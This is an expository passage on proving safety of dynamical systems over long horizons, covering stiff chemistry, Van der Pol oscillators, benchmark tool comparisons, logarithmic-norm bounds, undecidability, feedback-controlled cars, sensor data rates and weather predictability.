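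Inside the strip, $z' = \gamma y^2$ differs from $\gamma Y^2$ by at most about 0.2%. Since $Y$ depends only on $z$, this leaves a single non-stiff equation for $z$, whose speed is uncertain by about 0.2%. At $t = 40$, the true $z$ therefore lies between the values that the simplified equation gives at about $t = 39.92$ and $t = 40.08$. Both values are close to 0.9788, and they differ by about 0.0001. A validated solver is needed only for the simplified equation and for the first 0.002 time units, in which $y$ rises from zero to the strip.

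This bounds each concentration separately, so it could settle whether $x$ is below 0.05 at $t = 40$, which the conserved sum could not. But someone has to recognise the slow curve and verify a strip around it, which may be much harder in a system with many variables, several fast rates or no clear gap between fast and slow rates.

### Why stiffness and chaos limit proofs differently

If a solver's steps can't be much longer than $1/\Lambda$, the number of steps is roughly proportional to the fast rate times the horizon. Extending setting 3 from $t = 40$ to $t = 80$ would add about 44,000 steps to the total of 62,000. A horizon of a million time units would require about a billion steps, although very little happens in most of that time. That may be too many to compute, but better methods can reduce the number because the true set doesn't grow in the fast direction. Over the first 40 time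 units, a small deviation in that direction shrinks by a factor of about $e^{62{,}000}$.

A faster computer or a better method therefore extends the horizon for Robertson's reaction, even if the initial state is slightly uncertain. Neither can extend it for the position of a Lorenz trajectory once the method adds almost no width to the true set, because the true set itself grows.

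## Van der Pol oscillators: long horizons without chaos

The Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol studied an electrical circuit that settles into a steady oscillation by itself. With its one constant set to 1, the equations are

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = (1 - x^2)\,y - x.$$

The term $(1 - x^2)\,y$ adds energy while $|x| < 1$ and removes it while $|x| > 1$. Every trajectory except the resting point at zero therefore approaches the same closed loop, called a limit cycle, and goes round it about every 6.7 time units. The system isn't chaotic, and with this constant it is hardly stiff, so it isolates the effect of a long horizon.

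### The coupled benchmark

The 2026 comparison by Geretti and colleagues includes two such oscillators joined by a spring-like force of strength $b$:

$$x_1' = y_1, \qquad y_1' = (1 - x_1^2)\,y_1 + b(x_2 - x_1) - x_1,$$
$$x_2' = y_2, \qquad y_2' = (1 - x_2^2)\,y_2 - b(x_2 - x_1) - x_2.$$

At the start, both positions lie in $[1.25, 1.55]$ and both velocities in $[2.35, 2.45]$. The coupling strength $b$ is an unknown constant between 1 and 3, which the tools treat as a fifth variable with $b' = 0$. The tools must prove that the velocities stay below 2.75 for 7 time units, slightly more than one cycle. When the oscillators move in step, the coupling vanishes and each velocity peaks at about 2.7, so an enclosure can overestimate this peak by only about 0.05.

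| Tool | Time in seconds | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.4 | the whole task |
| PRoTECT | 338 | the whole task, up to a numerical tolerance |
| CORA | 571 | the whole task, in 13 parts |
| DynIbex | 1,028 | selected parts of the starting set |
| KeYmaera X | 6 | $b = 1$ and the first 0.1 time units |
| Ariadne | did not finish | nothing |

(The commentary on these results says that CORA didn't finish either, but that sentence is unchanged from the 2025 edition.)

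The unknown $b$ caused much of the difficulty. It multiplies the difference $x_2 - x_1$, which bends the reachable set, so CORA's developers had to split the starting set. They also placed two artificial surfaces across the flow. Early and late states cross such a surface at nearly the same place, so the set of crossing points is thinner than the set of states at any one moment. Without the surfaces, CORA's enclosure would have grown uncontrollably. Ariadne would have needed too many splittings to finish in a reasonable time. JuliaReach's polynomials were only linear in the starting state, and its listed settings include no splitting.

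PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates with sums of squares, and here it found one that depends on both time and state. Its solver was numerically unstable, and the certificate holds only to within $10^{-7}$, so the certificate still needs the kind of exact check that Parker applied to the Lorenz system. KeYmaera X needed 54 million proof steps for its 0.1 time units. Its formal version also forbids only states in which both velocities reach 2.75 together, which is weaker than limiting each one separately.

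DynIbex followed five sets of starting states, each with one variable fixed at an extreme value, and split them until it had made 363 runs. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, prove that the boundary of a starting box lands on the boundary of the set it moves to. The largest velocity in a closed, bounded set occurs on its boundary, so checking every face of the starting box would be enough. But a box in five variables has ten faces, and five sets can't cover them all. Without a further argument, DynIbex's result is not a proof for the whole starting set.

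### Shape and timing

Near the limit cycle, the part of a small deviation that points across the loop shrinks by a factor of more than 1,000 in each round. The part that points along the loop is a difference in timing, and it persists. If two trajectories are on the loop and one is 0.01 time units ahead, it stays 0.01 ahead forever. The distance between them varies from about 0.008 on the slow stretches to 0.05 on the fast ones, but it doesn't grow or shrink from one round to the next.

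Timing differences can grow if the equations are uncertain. Suppose an unknown constant makes one round take between 6.66 and 6.67 time units. After 100 rounds, the fastest and slowest trajectories are one time unit apart. After about 670 rounds, they are a whole round apart, and the reachable set at a single moment covers the entire loop. This growth is linear in time, so halving the uncertainty in the constant doubles the horizon, whereas in a chaotic system it adds only a fixed amount of time.

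If all trajectories approach a resting point, the differences between them die out. The comparison includes such a system, the Laub–Loomis model of enzyme activity, with seven variables and a horizon of 20. From starting boxes 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 wide, JuliaReach's final enclosures of the variable $x_4$ were 0.003, 0.019 and 0.031 wide, and DynIbex's were 0.01, 0.40 and 2.07 wide. The true final sets must fit inside JuliaReach's enclosures, so nearly all the width of DynIbex's two larger enclosures is overestimation.

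### The logarithmic norm

The logarithmic norm of a matrix $A$ turns such statements about shrinking and growth into bounds. Its definition is

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

For $x' = Ax$, an Euler step of length $h$ multiplies a deviation by $I + hA$, so $\mu(A)$ is the highest relative rate at which a deviation can grow. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest eigenvalue of $(A + A^T)/2$.

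Now let $x(t)$ be a true solution and $\xi(t)$ an approximate one that violates the equation by at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\|\xi' - f(\xi)\| \le \varepsilon$. The error $e = \xi - x$ satisfies $e' = Ae + r$. Here $A$ is the average of the Jacobian over the line segment between the two solutions, and $r$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is an upper bound on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian along all these segments, then

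$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = 2\,e \cdot Ae + 2\,e \cdot r \le 2\mu\|e\|^2 + 2\varepsilon\|e\|,$$

and therefore $\|e\|' \le \mu\|e\| + \varepsilon$. With an initial error of at most $\delta$, this gives

$$\|e(t)\| \le \delta e^{\mu t} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\left(e^{\mu t} - 1\right),$$

or $\delta + \varepsilon t$ if $\mu = 0$. Zhang and Yap use the bound in this form and credit it to Neumaier.

For example, let $\delta = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $t = 100$:

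| Rate $\mu$ | Part due to the initial error | Part added along the way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.1$ | 0.00000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| $0$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| $+0.1$ | 22.0 | 0.22 | 22.2 |

If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the horizon is about 46 time units for the expanding system and 99,000 for the neutral one. The contracting system's horizon is unlimited, because its error never exceeds the initial 0.001.

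The true behaviour of the Van der Pol oscillator is close to the neutral case, but the bound does not show this. Its logarithmic norm at the point $(x, y)$ is

$$\mu = \tfrac12\left[\,1 - x^2 + \sqrt{(1 - x^2)^2 + 4x^2y^2}\,\right],$$

which is never negative. Averaged over one round of the limit cycle, it is about 1 per time unit, slightly more than the Lyapunov exponent of the Lorenz system. Over 100 time units, the bound allows errors to grow by a factor of more than $10^{40}$, although a real deviation hardly grows at all. The logarithmic norm takes the worst direction at each moment, and no single deviation points in the worst direction all the way round.

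Changing the norm can improve the bound, but no fixed norm can make the rate negative in a convex region around the whole loop. If the rate were negative, two trajectories on the loop would keep approaching each other, but they stay a constant time apart. Lohner's method and Taylor models avoid this problem because they track how the system rotates each deviation.

### A solver with a proof that it halts

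Zhang and Yap's solver, which provably halts, relies on this bound. It keeps a record of all previous steps, whereas an ordinary validated solver completes a step and moves on. Whenever the latest box is wider than the user's tolerance, their solver divides the earlier steps into smaller ones and recomputes the boxes, halving the starting box if necessary.

Once the small steps are short enough, the program can follow the middle of the box with Euler's method. The logarithmic norm bounds both the error of this path and the spread of the trajectories around it. The core of the halting proof is that the factor $e^{\mu t}$ is finite over a finite time, so a finite number of halvings brings the final box below the tolerance.

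Where the rate is positive, the program can use powers such as $1/x$ to switch to coordinates in which the rate is negative. For $x' = x$ with $x \ge 1$, the variable $u = 1/x$ satisfies $u' = -u$, so distances in $u$ shrink as $e^{-t}$. Converting back to $x$ multiplies small distances by $x^2$, which has grown as $e^{2t}$, so distances in $x$ still grow as $e^t$. The change of coordinates can therefore remove overestimation but not true divergence.

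A shrunken starting box is no use for a safety proof that must cover every allowed start. Zhang and Yap's 2026 version therefore splits the box wherever the first algorithm would have shrunk it, and deals with each piece separately. The result is a collection of boxes that covers the true final set and extends at most $\varepsilon$ beyond it in any variable. For a starting box of width $w$ in $n$ dimensions, the number of calls to the first algorithm is at most of the order of

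$$\left(\frac{2w\,e^{\mu T}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n},$$

where $\mu$ bounds the logarithmic norm over the region the trajectories pass through. (Zhang and Yap rescale time so that $T = 1$.) With $w = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $n = 2$ and $T = 100$, this is about 1,600 for a neutral system. For a rate of $+0.1$ it is almost $10^{12}$, and for a rate of $-0.1$ a single call is enough. The work within each call grows much more slowly, since the number of refinement rounds depends on the logarithm of $e^{\mu T}/\varepsilon$. But the analysis counts a whole Taylor expansion as one step, whatever the number of variables.

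For the single Van der Pol oscillator, the bound is far too pessimistic. In *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, Zhang and Yap replace the Euler steps with Taylor steps and start from a box of half-width 0.1 around $(-3, 3)$, well outside the limit cycle. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a horizon of 2, their program produced 4,098 boxes in 34 seconds. The logarithmic norm at that starting point is already about 5.8, which puts the theoretical bound above $10^{13}$ calls. Their printed equation has the sign of the damping term reversed, but the computed enclosures fit the usual sign. The Taylor steps made little difference here, saving only one second. On the Lorenz system, over one time unit, they cut the time from 1.75 seconds to 0.27.

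A horizon of 2 is less than a third of a cycle, so these runs provide little evidence about long horizons. Zhang and Yap also compared the 2026 algorithm with VNODE-LP, CAPD and a simple baseline solver. The 2026 algorithm's final enclosure was narrower in all cases but one, and the advantage grew with the horizon. Some of the advantage presumably comes from splitting the starting box. The implementation uses ordinary machine precision, whereas the halting proof assumes that precision can be increased as needed.

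### From one round to all time

Even a perfect solver needs more and more computation for longer and longer horizons if it has to follow the trajectories all the way. For a system that keeps returning to the same states, it can stop after one round. Suppose that an enclosure shows that every trajectory from $X_0$ is back in $X_0$ after a time $P$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_P(X_0) \subseteq X_0.$$

The states at time $P$ are then allowed starting states, so the same computation applies to every later round. If the enclosure for the interval from 0 to $P$ contains no forbidden states, the system is safe forever. The argument also holds with disturbances, as long as the same disturbances are allowed in every round.

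A fixed return time is a bad choice for a limit cycle. Differences in timing don't shrink, so if $X_0$ is a small box around a point of the loop, the set at time $P$ is about as long in the direction of the loop as $X_0$, and any added error makes it stick out of $X_0$. A better choice for $X_0$ is a short line segment across the loop (or, in higher dimensions, a piece of a surface). We then compare $X_0$ with the points where its trajectories next cross that line or surface, even if they cross at different times. Only the deviation across the loop matters, and that deviation shrinks. Tucker's proof for the Lorenz attractor uses the same kind of return, with thousands of small squares because the system stretches each of them.

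A system simple enough to work by hand has a distance $r$ from the centre and an angle $\theta$, with

$$r' = 1 - r + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.05, \qquad 0.9 \le \theta' \le 1.1.$$

Both $w$ and the speed of rotation may change at any time within these limits. Let $X_0$ be the segment with $\theta = 0$ and $r$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the forbidden states be those with $r \ge 1.2$.

The deviation $r - 1$ has a logarithmic norm of $-1$, so the error bound with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives

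$$|r(t) - 1| \le 0.1\,e^{-t} + 0.05\,(1 - e^{-t}).$$

During the first round this bound never exceeds 0.1, so $r$ stays at or below 1.1. The round takes at least $2\pi/1.1 \approx 5.71$ time units. By then the bound has fallen to 0.0502, and the trajectory crosses the segment again with $r$ between 0.9498 and 1.0502. These values lie inside $X_0$, so $r$ never reaches 1.2, however long the system runs. A solver that added 0.04 of unnecessary width in each round could still prove that $r$ stays below 1.2.

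The uncertainty in the angle, by contrast, keeps growing. The fastest trajectory gains up to 0.2 radians per time unit on the slowest, so its lead can reach a full turn after about 31 time units. From then on, nothing is known about where on the loop the system is, but the guarantee about $r$ still holds.

The Van der Pol benchmark has a finite horizon, so no tool had to check for a return. For the Laub–Loomis model, PRoTECT proved the required limit on $x_4$ for unlimited time by using optimisation to find an invariant set. That took 4.4 seconds for each starting box, less than Ariadne, CORA or DynIbex needed for 20 time units. A controller can sometimes make a system contract when it doesn't do so by itself, as with a car.

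### Whether this can always be done

No method can settle every question of this kind over unlimited time, because a simple dynamical system can simulate a computer. The same reason applies to the long-run distributions discussed earlier.

Picture a computer that reads and writes digits on an endless tape. Take the digits from its reading head to the right as a number $R = 0.d_1d_2d_3\ldots$, and those to the left, nearest first, as a number $L$. To replace $d_1$ by the digit $w$ and move one place to the right, the machine only has to compute

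$$R \to 10R - d_1, \qquad L \to \frac{L + w}{10}.$$

Moves to the left work the same way in reverse, and a third variable can record which instruction comes next. The program then becomes a point that moves in a bounded region according to a few linear rules. The point enters the part that represents "halt" exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it reaches a given region.

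Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that the smooth motion of a particle in three dimensions can imitate a computer in this way. There is then no general method for predicting the particle's long-term behaviour, even when its starting point is known exactly. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli later proved a similar result, mentioned at the beginning, for systems with piecewise constant velocities.

These constructions in a bounded region need an exact state. Each move to the right multiplies an error in $R$ by ten, so an error of $10^{-20}$ spoils the computation after about 20 moves. With a disturbance of fixed size, the system can't store an unlimited number of digits, so the construction fails.

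A finite search is then often enough. Suppose the state stays in a bounded region and the system would remain safe even if the disturbances were slightly larger. A program can divide the region into cells so small that confusing two states in the same cell has less effect than the extra disturbance. For each cell, a solver can list the cells that trajectories starting there may pass through in a short fixed time. The program starts with the cells that cover $X_0$ and adds reachable cells until it finds no new ones. It must stop because there are finitely many cells, and the margin ensures that none of the cells it finds contains a forbidden state. With many variables, though, there may be far too many cells, and without a margin the program may keep refining the grid without ever reaching an answer.

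A disturbance doesn't help in the same way if the state can grow without limit. Daniel Graça and colleagues later constructed polynomial differential equations that simulate any Turing machine despite small errors. The equations encode the machine's tape as whole numbers, which can become arbitrarily large but are easy to tell apart.

This rules out a single algorithm that is right about every system, but not an answer for a particular one. Similarly, programmers can prove that a given loop ends despite Turing's theorem. The example with $r$ and $\theta$ took a few lines to settle, and the Lorenz equations have a trapping ellipsoid although they are chaotic.

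Some safe systems must nevertheless lack a proof of safety. If a trajectory from a known starting point enters the interior of the forbidden region, a sufficiently accurate computation will eventually confirm it. If every safe system also had a proof in some fixed set of axioms, a program could run that computation while searching through all possible proofs. One of the two would always succeed, so the program could decide whether any given system is safe, which no program can do.

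A finite time horizon removes this obstacle, but the problem can still be hard to compute. Zhang and Yap's algorithm then always halts if solutions exist, but they regard it as an open problem whether an algorithm can check this condition in general. They also cite Ker-I Ko's result that solving differential equations is PSPACE-complete, even with one variable on the unit square, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time.

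## A car under feedback control: renewed measurement and correction

The systems so far ran without intervention, but a car's computer measures the car's state many times a second and steers against any deviation from the planned path. Such corrections can stop the reachable set from growing. A new measurement also lets us replace a wide enclosure with a narrow one, although the measurement itself doesn't change how the system moves.

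### The traffic benchmark

The 2026 comparison by Geretti and colleagues includes a car that must follow a planned path through a traffic scene. The scene comes from CommonRoad, a framework of test problems for motion planners. The model is

$$\delta' = u_1 + w_1, \quad \psi' = \frac{v}{l}\tan\delta, \quad v' = u_2 + w_2, \quad s_x' = v\cos\psi, \quad s_y' = v\sin\psi,$$

where $\delta$ is the steering angle, $\psi$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $(s_x, s_y)$ the position and $l$ the distance between the axles. The controller sets the steering rate $u_1$ and the acceleration $u_2$ by the rule

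$$u = u_{\mathrm{ref}} + K(x + z - x_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the planned state, $u_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the planned command, $z$ the measurement error and $K$ a matrix that sets how strongly the car reacts to each kind of deviation.

The disturbances are at most 0.02 rad/s for the steering rate and 0.3 m/s² for the acceleration, and they may change at any moment. The sensors may be wrong by up to 0.0004 rad in both angles, 0.006 m/s in speed and 2 mm in each position coordinate.

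The tools must prove that the car hits no obstacle and stays on the road. To do this, they convert the enclosure of the five variables into the area that the car's body might cover. They must also prove that the controller never commands a steering rate above 0.7 or an acceleration above 11. The equations assume that the car carries out every command in full, so without proof that the commands stay within these limits, the safety proof might not apply to a real car.

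Three tools succeeded: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. But JuliaReach solved an easier problem, because it treated the disturbances as unknown constants. CORA used the linear approximations described earlier, in steps of 0.005 seconds. PRoTECT couldn't take part because it handles only polynomials, and the model contains sines and cosines. KeYmaera X completed a proof, but a newly introduced bug made the proof fail the final check that the statement proved was the original one.

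### How feedback changes the growth rate

A system with one variable shows what the controller contributes. Take

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.05,$$

with a start within 0.01 of zero. Without control, $u = 0$ and deviations grow as $e^t$. After 5 time units, $x$ may be as far as 8.9 from zero.

Now let the controller apply $u = -3(x + z)$, where the measurement error $z$ is at most 0.01. Inserting this gives

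$$x' = -2x - 3z + w.$$

The growth rate has changed from $+1$ to $-2$. The last two terms together never exceed 0.08, so $|x|$ stays at or below $0.08/2 = 0.04$ for all time. In general, for a growth rate $a$, a controller strength $k > a$, a measurement error $d$ and a disturbance bound $w$, the long-run bound is

$$\frac{kd + w}{k - a}.$$

A stronger controller lowers the bound, to 0.016 for $k = 11$, but never below the measurement error. A real controller can't be arbitrarily strong, because it measures at intervals and holds its command in between. With an interval of 0.1, each period multiplies a deviation by $1.105 - 0.105k$. For $k = 3$ this factor is 0.79, but for $k = 25$ it is $-1.52$, so the car or machine swings further out with every correction. Euler's method fails on stiff equations in the same way when the step is too long for the fast rate.

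### The same calculation for the car

Suppose the car drives along a nearly straight path at 10 m/s and its axles are 2.5 m apart. If $y$ is its sideways deviation, the steering part of the model becomes approximately

$$\delta' = u_1 + w_1, \qquad \psi' = 4\delta, \qquad y' = 10\psi.$$

Without feedback, a constant steering disturbance of 0.02 moves the car sideways by $0.133\,t^3$ metres after $t$ seconds. That is 13 cm after one second and 3.6 m, about the width of a lane, after three. The growth is cubic, not exponential, but it still limits a proof of lane-keeping to a few seconds.

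With the feedback $u_1 = -6\delta - 3\psi - 0.2y$, deviations die out roughly as $e^{-2t}$. The benchmark's sensor errors change this command by at most

$$6 \times 0.0004 + 3 \times 0.0004 + 0.2 \times 0.002 = 0.004.$$

A constant error in the steering rate eventually pushes the car sideways by five times the size of the error, and a varying error of the same size can't push it further. Once the small starting errors have died out, the car therefore stays within $5 \times (0.02 + 0.004) = 0.12$ m of its path, however long it drives. If the position sensor were wrong by 10 cm instead of 2 mm, the bound would be 0.22 m.

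Whether a proof can obtain this result depends on how it measures distance. In the Euclidean norm, the logarithmic norm of the controlled system is about $+5$, which would allow deviations to grow by a factor of about 150 per second. An error in heading can indeed produce a sideways deviation quickly before the controller removes it. A solver therefore has to weight the variables suitably or, as CORA does, track how the set turns and stretches.

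The calculation also shows the effect of JuliaReach's simplification. A constant disturbance is already the worst case for the sideways position, but a disturbance that reverses at the right moment causes up to twice the heading error of a constant one.

### Measurement without correction

Many systems allow measurement but no control. Suppose that uncertainty about the state grows at a rate $a$, that a sensor with error at most $d$ takes a reading every $s$ time units, and that the disturbance is at most $w$. By the error bound from the Van der Pol section, with the measurement error as the starting error, the largest error before the next reading is

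$$d\,e^{as} + \frac{w}{a}\left(e^{as} - 1\right).$$

For $a = 1$, $d = 0.01$ and $w = 0.05$ this gives:

| Interval $s$ | Part due to the sensor | Part due to the disturbance | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.086 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.319 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 7.37 | 8.85 |

To keep the error below 0.1, the sensor must take a reading at least every 0.92 time units. A perfect sensor would extend this interval only to 1.10, because most of the error comes from the disturbance. Any delay adds to the interval, so if each reading arrives 0.2 time units late, the largest error for $s = 1$ rises from 0.113 to 0.149.

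The bound is the same in every interval. It limits how uncertain we will be about the state at each future moment. With a reading every time unit, we can be certain today that at $t = 100$ we will know the state to within 0.113. But the set of states the system might be in at $t = 100$, as computed today, is as wide as it was without any sensor. A proof about the position itself can cover only the time from one reading to the next. That may be enough to sound an alarm, if it leaves someone enough time to act.

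For a nonlinear system, $a$ must bound the growth rate everywhere the state might be. At the Lorenz system's average rate of 0.91, errors grow by about 10% in 0.1 time units. Near the resting point at the origin, where the rate is about 11.8, they can more than triple in that time.

### How many bits a sensor must send

A sensor reading also has to reach the computer that needs it. In a time $s$, a channel with a capacity of $R$ bits per time unit can distinguish $2^{Rs}$ cases. Meanwhile, the range of possible states becomes $e^{as}$ times as wide. To narrow it down to its previous width each time, the channel needs $2^{Rs} \ge e^{as}$, or

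$$R \ge \frac{a}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,a.$$

With several variables, the data rates needed for all expanding directions add up, and shrinking directions need no bits. By the data-rate theorem, the channel must carry at least the sum of the positive exponents divided by $\ln 2$, in bits per time unit, to keep the estimation error bounded. *A subgradient algorithm for data-rate optimization in the remote state estimation problem* (Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl, 2021) reports from earlier work that this bound is exact for linear systems.

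The Lorenz system has one positive Lyapunov exponent, 0.91, so following a typical trajectory takes at least 1.3 bits per time unit. That is about one bit for each return to the plane Tucker used in his proof.

A guarantee for every starting point can require far more. Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020), in *Remote state estimation problem*, distinguish several grades of observation. The weakest requires the error to stay below any chosen limit, provided the first estimate is accurate enough. The minimum rate is the system's topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows. But the first estimate may have to be much more accurate than the later ones. *Regular observation* rules this out by requiring the error to stay within a fixed multiple of the initial error.

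The minimum rate for regular observation is the restoration entropy, which Matveev and Pogromsky introduced in *Observation of nonlinear systems via finite capacity channels*. After a tiny ball of possible states has moved for a long time, covering it takes some number of balls of the original size. The base-2 logarithm of that number, divided by the time, is the required rate for the worst starting point. This also suggests an observer in which sender and receiver compute the same cover, and the sender transmits the index of the ball that contains the true state.

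For the Lorenz system in a trapping ball of radius 43.9, Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl give a restoration entropy of 17.06 bits per time unit, 13 times the figure for a typical trajectory. This is exactly the growth rate at the origin, 11.83, divided by $\ln 2$. Typical trajectories stay near the origin only briefly, but trajectories from some starting points stay there for arbitrarily long times, and the guarantee must cover those too.

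Their program finds this value by adjusting a measure of distance that varies from place to place. With ordinary distance, its estimate is 24.4 bits. After 3,538 rounds of improvement, the estimate agrees with the exact value to ten digits. *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints* (Hafstein and Kawan, 2018) had earlier computed an upper bound of 15.37 bits. That bound is too low for regular observation, because the region it covers includes the origin, which alone requires 17.06 bits.

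According to *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (2018), the restoration entropy is strictly larger than the topological entropy for most systems. The higher rate provides robustness, because topological entropy can jump when the model changes slightly, while an upper bound on restoration entropy then needs only a small correction.

These theorems assume that there are no disturbances. Hafstein and Kawan cite a result by Andrey Savkin that, under genuine noise, the rate needed for arbitrarily small errors is infinite. The one-variable system shows why. To bring the error back to $e$ after each interval, the message must distinguish at least

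$$e^{as} + \frac{w}{a\,e}\left(e^{as} - 1\right)$$

cases. With $a = s = 1$ and $w = 0.05$, this is 4 cases, or two bits, for $e = 0.1$, but 89 cases, or seven bits, for $e = 0.001$. The number grows without limit as $e$ shrinks, because the disturbance keeps producing deviations that no earlier message could have described. Any fixed tolerance still needs only a finite rate.

A car's internal network carries millions of bits per second, so sensor accuracy and delay limit control much more than the bit rate does. The theorem matters more for systems with very many expanding directions.

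### Horizons with neural-network controllers

The benchmark car's controller is a matrix, so its effect on the growth rate is easy to compute. Many newer controllers are neural networks. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on such controllers (Sasaki, Wooding, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 tasks, with horizons from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The table lists seven of these tasks.

| Task | Horizon | Control period | Tools that proved it |
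|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | 0.1 s | all four |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | 0.1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Steering a robot past an obstacle (robust controller) | 6 s | 0.2 s | all four |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 10 s | 0.2 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | 0.02 s | CORA, for a smaller starting set |
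| Steadying a cart on a spring | 20 s | 1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Limiting a spacecraft's speed before docking | 40 s | 1 s | JuliaReach, for a smaller starting set |

The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of once per control period. This can change the result, so a proof holds only for the timing used in the model. On another task, a pendulum with a control period of 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved the controller correct, but a simulated run with continuous feedback violated the requirement.

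In each control period, a tool encloses all commands that the network might give for the current set of states, and then encloses the motion under those commands. If the enclosure doesn't record which command belongs to which state, the correction acts like an additional disturbance. Each command can then add needless width to the enclosure, even while the true set shrinks.

The pole on the cart may be so difficult because its horizon of 10 seconds contains 500 control periods, compared with 20 for the cart on a spring. CORA's proof covers only 40% of the starting range in each of the four variables, or 2.6% of the starting set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the high control frequency makes the enclosures wider.

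They attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. But the limit can't fully explain it, because CORA's enclosure of the position itself explodes while the simulations look stable. Without thrust, the spacecraft's equations have no exponentially growing solutions. Much of the enclosure's growth probably comes from the method, and a better tool may well reach 40 seconds.

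Splitting the starting set often helps, but it adds computing time. For the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, though CORA finished in 33 seconds. Changing how the controller is trained can help more. The robot task has two controllers of the same size, one trained in the usual way on single states and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

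None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, and each proof covers only a few seconds. A car that drives for hours can use a series of these short proofs.

### Online verification

In online verification, the car's computer repeats the proof while driving. Each proof covers a short manoeuvre followed by a fallback, a plan that ends in a safe state, usually a standstill. The procedure runs as follows:

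1. While the car carries out a verified manoeuvre, the computer plans the next one, together with a new fallback.
2. From the latest measurement, it encloses the states that the car might be in when the new manoeuvre begins, and then the area that the car might cover until it has stopped.
3. It checks that this area doesn't overlap with anywhere other road users could be at the same time. Enclosing pedestrians in this way is a problem of its own, which the section on crowds takes up.
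4. If the proof is finished in time, the car carries out the new manoeuvre. Otherwise it follows the fallback it has already verified.

A car at 20 m/s might plan half a second ahead, with full braking at 8 m/s² as its fallback. With the benchmark's acceleration disturbance of 0.3 m/s², it could speed up slightly during the manoeuvre and then brake at only 7.7 m/s². In the worst case it needs 36.4 m and 3.1 seconds to stop. If the proof shows that this stretch of road stays free, the car can drive on for half a second before it needs a new proof.

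The car starts in a safe state, standing still, and in every cycle it either obtains a new verified fallback or uses the old one. By induction, the guarantee holds for the whole drive. Each proof needs to cover at most about three seconds, however long the drive is. The Van der Pol section used a similar argument, in which every trajectory returned to its starting set. Here the road ahead is different each time, so the computer can't do all the proofs in advance.

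An enclosure that is too wide makes the car brake unnecessarily but doesn't make it unsafe. A car that brakes this way often would be useless in traffic.

In this example the computer also has less than half a second to complete the proof, whereas the tools in the traffic benchmark took between 32 and 573 seconds for one scene. But much of the work can be done beforehand. Engineers could prove once, for all paths with limited curvature, speed and acceleration, that the controller keeps the car within some distance of its plan, such as the 12 cm calculated above. During the drive, the computer would then only have to widen the planned path by that distance and check it for collisions.

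### Actuators, sensors and safe states

Feedback can hold an unstable system only if the actuators are strong enough. Suppose the system is $x' = x + u + w$, with the command limited to $|u| \le 1$. Once $|x|$ exceeds 0.95, a disturbance of 0.05 can push the state further away despite the strongest possible correction, so no controller can guarantee to bring it back. The car has a similar limit. With the feedback above, a sideways deviation of 3.5 m alone would require a steering rate of 0.7, the most the benchmark allows.

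Sensors must deliver readings before the state can leave the region from which recovery is possible. In the one-variable example, the controller with $k = 3$ keeps $|x|$ below 0.04. If the sensor then fails and the command drops to zero, the state can reach 0.95 after 2.4 time units, so a backup sensor has to take over before then. A fallback triggered by a sensor failure must also work without that sensor, and its proof has to allow for the error that builds up in the meantime.

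The fallback must end in a set of states where the system can remain indefinitely. For a car, these can be the states in which it stands still with the brakes on. Another driver may still run into it, so the proof shows only that the car doesn't drive into anyone. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback might end in a holding pattern, which is safe only as long as the fuel lasts. Some places are also unsuitable for stopping a car, so the planner must rule out any fallback that ends on a railway crossing, for example.

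## The weather

Lorenz's three equations describe air turning over in a single loop, while the atmosphere contains jet streams, cyclones, thunderstorms and gusts that all affect one another. Each further correct digit in the initial state extends the horizon of the Lorenz system by the same amount, but in the atmosphere each one seems to add less time than the last. Most meteorologists accept that even near-perfect data could not extend day-by-day forecasts far beyond two weeks.

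Lorenz explained why in a 1972 talk whose title asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within those systems double faster, and errors in the eddies within the clouds double faster still.

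### Why finer data buy less time

Suppose observations capture all motions above a certain size perfectly and none below it. The unobserved eddies soon spoil the forecast for eddies twice their size, which then spoil the forecast for the next size up, until the error reaches the cyclone. If a better network halves the smallest size observed, the error takes one more step to reach the cyclone, but that step is the quickest because the smallest eddies change fastest.

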